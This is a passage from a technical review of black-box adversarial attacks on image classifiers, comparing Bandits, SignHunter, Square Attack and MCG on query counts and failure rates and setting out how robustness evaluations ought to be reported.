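The results for the rivals on small images also look too poor. Bandits failed on 95% of CIFAR-10 images under $\ell_\infty$ but on only 39% under $\ell_2$, even though the $\ell_\infty$ limit allowed perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm about five times as large. *Random Logit Scaling*, from 2026, also attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, with the same budget and almost the same $\ell_\infty$ limit (0.05 instead of 0.047), and reported that Bandits succeeded on every image and NES on 99.5%. The two papers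 attacked different networks, but that seems unlikely to explain why Bandits succeeded on 5% of images in one and 100% in the other.

The settings are a more likely cause. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned the competing attacks on an artificial loss function, using 25 images per test, and chose a learning rate of 0.0001 for Bandits under $\ell_\infty$. Ilyas and colleagues had used 100, which is a million times larger. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also used pixel values from 0 to 255 on CIFAR-10, which makes the gradient 255 times smaller than with values from 0 to 1. With steps that small, the exponentiated update may round to no change at all in 32-bit arithmetic. This is a guess, but it would also explain why the same learning rate did much less harm on ImageNet, where pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

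The SignHunter paper includes all the settings used and an invitation to submit better-tuned versions. SignHunter has nothing to tune, which is an advantage when queries are expensive. The ImageNet results under $\ell_\infty$ are the most convincing in the comparison, because their figures for NES and Bandits are close to those in the Bandits paper.

### Square Attack: trying random squares

Square Attack doesn't estimate the gradient or its signs. The $\ell_\infty$ version goes as follows:

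1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each of the three colours up or down by the full $\epsilon$, with random signs.
2. Choose a square at a random position. Its size follows a fixed schedule.
3. For each colour, pick a random sign and set the whole square to $\epsilon$ above or below the original photograph.
4. Query the new image. Keep the change if it lowers the margin between the true class and its strongest competitor, and otherwise discard it.
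5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the budget runs out.

Each attempt takes one query. The squares start at 5% of the image's area, or about 67 by 67 pixels on Inception v3, and shrink to 4 by 4 by the end of a 10,000-query budget. In the $\ell_2$ version, all regions share one limit on the perturbation's length, so the attack removes the perturbation from one square and uses the freed length in another.

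*Square Attack* justifies the square shape of its changes by how convolutional networks process images. Their first layer applies small filters to every patch of the image, and a change influences a filter's output most when it covers the whole patch. A 3 by 3 filter fits inside a 6 by 6 square in 16 positions. With the same area, a 12 by 3 strip has room for only 10 positions, and a line of 36 pixels has room for none.

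The method therefore still relies on the similarity of neighbouring pixels, like the tiles in Bandits, but its squares can lie anywhere instead of on a fixed grid. On ResNet-50, the complete attack averaged 73 queries. Changing the design raised that average to 91 when the attack started from random noise instead of stripes, to 153 when each value inside the square got its own sign, and to 339 when the changed pixels were scattered across the image.

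The simplest version, with scattered pixels, independent signs and a random start, averaged 393 queries and failed on no images. Bandits averaged 727 queries on the same network and failed on 1.4% of images. So even random search with no assumption about neighbouring pixels did better than a gradient estimate with two priors, probably because the random search tries a full-size perturbation with every query, as SignHunter does. This comparison covers only one network, which was easy to fool.

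The next table gives failure rates and failure-adjusted averages for three ImageNet classifiers, calculated from the results in *Square Attack*. The perturbation limits were 0.05 under $\ell_\infty$ and 5 under $\ell_2$.

| Norm | Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | Bandits | 3.4%, 1,264 | 1.4%, 857 | 2.0%, 586 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | SignHunter | 1.0%, 566 | 0.1%, 139 | 0.3%, 125 |
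| $\ell_\infty$ | Square Attack | 0.3%, 226 | 0.0%, 73 | 0.0%, 31 |
| $\ell_2$ | Bandits | 9.8%, 2,320 | 6.8%, 1,555 | 10.2%, 1,479 |
| $\ell_2$ | SimBA | 35.5%, 3,970 | 12.7%, 1,778 | 7.9%, 1,206 |
| $\ell_2$ | Square Attack | 7.1%, 1,732 | 0.7%, 682 | 0.8%, 454 |

Square Attack has the lowest average number of queries in every column under both norms. The differences in failure rate between it and SignHunter are less certain. The test used 1,000 photographs, of which Inception v3 probably labels about 780 correctly, so failure rates of 0.3% and 1.0% correspond to roughly two and eight failures. The small sample matters much less for the query comparison because the gap is large.

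Square Attack needed a median of one query on VGG16 under $\ell_\infty$, so its initial random stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half of the images. A test this easy can't distinguish good attacks from very good ones. Harder tests use a smaller perturbation limit, a target class or a more robust network.

### Where the attacks stand now

The table above leaves out NES, but a larger benchmark, *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), includes it. The benchmark collects 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks in one code base and runs them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. It covers targeted and untargeted attacks under both norms, with 988 evaluations of score-based attacks alone.

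Among score-based attacks without a surrogate, Square Attack was the best random-search method, and SignHunter was the best of those that Zheng and colleagues class as gradient estimation, which include NES. Attacks that combine queries with a surrogate did better still. MCG came first in both targeted and untargeted tests, closely followed by P-RGF, which biases random directions towards a surrogate's gradient.

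MCG trains a network on a surrogate model to generate perturbations for a given image, then adjusts the network using the target's answers to queries. Zheng and colleagues credit its success to two kinds of transfer, from one image to another and from one model to another. An attacker therefore needs a surrogate for the same task and a set of images to train the generator on. Suya and colleagues place attacks of this kind among those with the most generous assumptions about the attacker, because they require plenty of data similar to the target's training data.

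MCG's lead therefore matters most to a tester who can obtain such data. For other testers, Square Attack's result is probably the better guide.

The benchmark suggests that a sample of 1,000 images is enough to rank attacks fairly reliably. Zheng and colleagues drew five different sets of that size, each with one photograph from every ImageNet class, and the ranking hardly changed. Results varied much more between single images. Some images resisted nearly every attack, and visualisations suggested that these lay far from the classifier's decision boundaries. A comparison of two attacks should therefore use the same images for both, particularly in a small test.

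The choice of network matters more than the sample. ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were easy to attack, while attacks on ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, two newer designs, usually needed more queries and failed more often. Zheng and colleagues measure this difficulty by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate. If the average covers only successes, the ratio still undercounts the queries used in failed attacks. In the Inception v3 test by Ilyas and colleagues, the ratio for NES would be 2,230, but the attack used 4,588 queries for each adversarial image.

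In 2026 researchers still run the 2018 attacks, mostly to test defences, but they also run them on undefended classifiers, which allows a new comparison. On the undefended ResNet-50 in *Random Logit Scaling*, NES and Bandits each failed on less than 1% of images. In 2018, with the same perturbation limit and query budget, NES failed on 10.4% and Bandits on 3.4%. The gap between them has almost disappeared, perhaps because of better settings or because the later test used only images that the classifier got right.

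At this budget, failure rates no longer distinguish the attacks on ordinary classifiers, though they still do at a smaller budget. Javeri and colleagues allowed only 1,000 queries, and Bandits succeeded on 87.1% of images against their undefended ResNet-50. These results don't change the order in the benchmark, but they suggest that a weak result for NES or Bandits on an undefended network is a reason to check the implementation.

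### A fixed limit or the smallest change

Most of these tests fix the perturbation limit and count queries. An attacker might instead search for the smallest perturbation that works, as ZOO does. Suya and colleagues find that attacks that don't estimate gradients, such as random search, tend to do better under a fixed limit, especially under $\ell_\infty$. They find that gradient estimation does better on deep networks when the aim is to minimise the perturbation.

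A plausible explanation is that the sizes of the gradient's entries matter only in the second task. Under a fixed $\ell_\infty$ limit, successful perturbations usually change almost every value by the full $\epsilon$, so the attacker only has to choose whether to raise or lower each one. To shrink a perturbation, the attacker has to know which changes contribute least to the wrong label.

On ImageNet under $\ell_2$, Bandits did better than SignHunter and Square Attack did better than Bandits. All three worked within a fixed perturbation limit, so the distinction isn't simply between the two norms. A tester who needs the smallest successful perturbation shouldn't pick an attack from a table of fixed-limit results.

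### Rivals with less access

A new attack may look better than older ones only because it uses more knowledge. Suya and colleagues found papers that made such unequal comparisons. In one, the new attack had the advantage of querying the target. When the researchers combined surrogate models with a rival attack that had looked weaker, the paper's claim to have the best attack no longer held.

The same caution applies to comparing MCG with Square Attack. Only MCG used surrogates, so the gap between their results reflects both the surrogates and the method. A fairer test would start Square Attack from an image that already fools the surrogate, which Suya and colleagues describe as an established way to improve query attacks. If MCG still did better, the remaining gap would be due to its method.

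More access doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. In the top-k tests, a label-only attack mostly did better than attacks with access to a score. A good comparison therefore includes strong attacks that need *less* access than the new one, and lets attacks use the extra information if they can.

A reader can check most of these problems only if the report states the following:

| Subject | What the report should state |
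|---|---|
| Access | all scores, the top k or labels only, and any rounding of inputs or outputs |
| Goal | untargeted, or targeted with the rule for choosing the target class |
| Perturbation | the norm, the limit and the pixel scale |
| Queries | the budget, and whether it includes label checks, restarts and preparation |
| Images | how many, how the tester chose them, and whether the classifier labelled them correctly at first |
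| Tuning | the settings, the network used to choose them, and the effort spent on rival attacks |
| Surrogates | their architecture and training data, and which attacks had them |

A report should also give computing time if the attack does much of its work on a surrogate model. Suya and colleagues argue that transfer attacks should be compared at equal running time instead of equal numbers of steps, because some attacks can run many more steps in the same time and then succeed more often.

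### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack is little evidence by itself that a classifier is robust, because the attack may have been too weak. The classifier's accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on its true robustness, and a stronger attack can lower that accuracy.

For example, *Square Attack* reports results on an MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.3. The table gives its accuracy under attacks with an $\ell_2$ limit of 2.5 instead. The black-box attacks were allowed 10,000 queries.

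| Attack | Access | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | scores | 94.9% |
| SimBA | scores | 75.8% |
| PGD, one start | full network | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 starts | full network | 36.0% |
| Bandits | scores | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | scores | 2.4% |

Testing with SignHunter alone would have made this classifier look very robust. SignHunter spreads the $\ell_2$ limit evenly over all 784 pixels, so it can change each by only 0.09. The network had learned to withstand changes of 0.3, so the attack had almost no chance of succeeding. White-box access didn't solve the problem either, because the network's gradients were misleading.

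Square Attack isn't always the strongest attack. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a defence called logit squeezing, it reduced accuracy to 7.2%, while PGD with 100 starts reduced it to 1.7%. Testers should therefore run several different attacks and count the classifier as robust on an image only if all of them fail. Reporting the classifier's accuracy under the single strongest attack is less strict, because different attacks may fool it on different images.

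When strong attacks of different kinds leave a classifier with about the same accuracy, their agreement is much better evidence of robustness than any single result, although it doesn't rule out a stronger attack. On one MNIST classifier, under the $\ell_\infty$ limit it was trained for, SignHunter left an accuracy of 91.47% with 5,000 queries per image, Square Attack left 88.25%, and the best white-box attack at the time left 88.13%. Getting this evidence took many queries, since Square Attack ran up to 50 times per image with 20,000 queries each time, for a total of up to a million.
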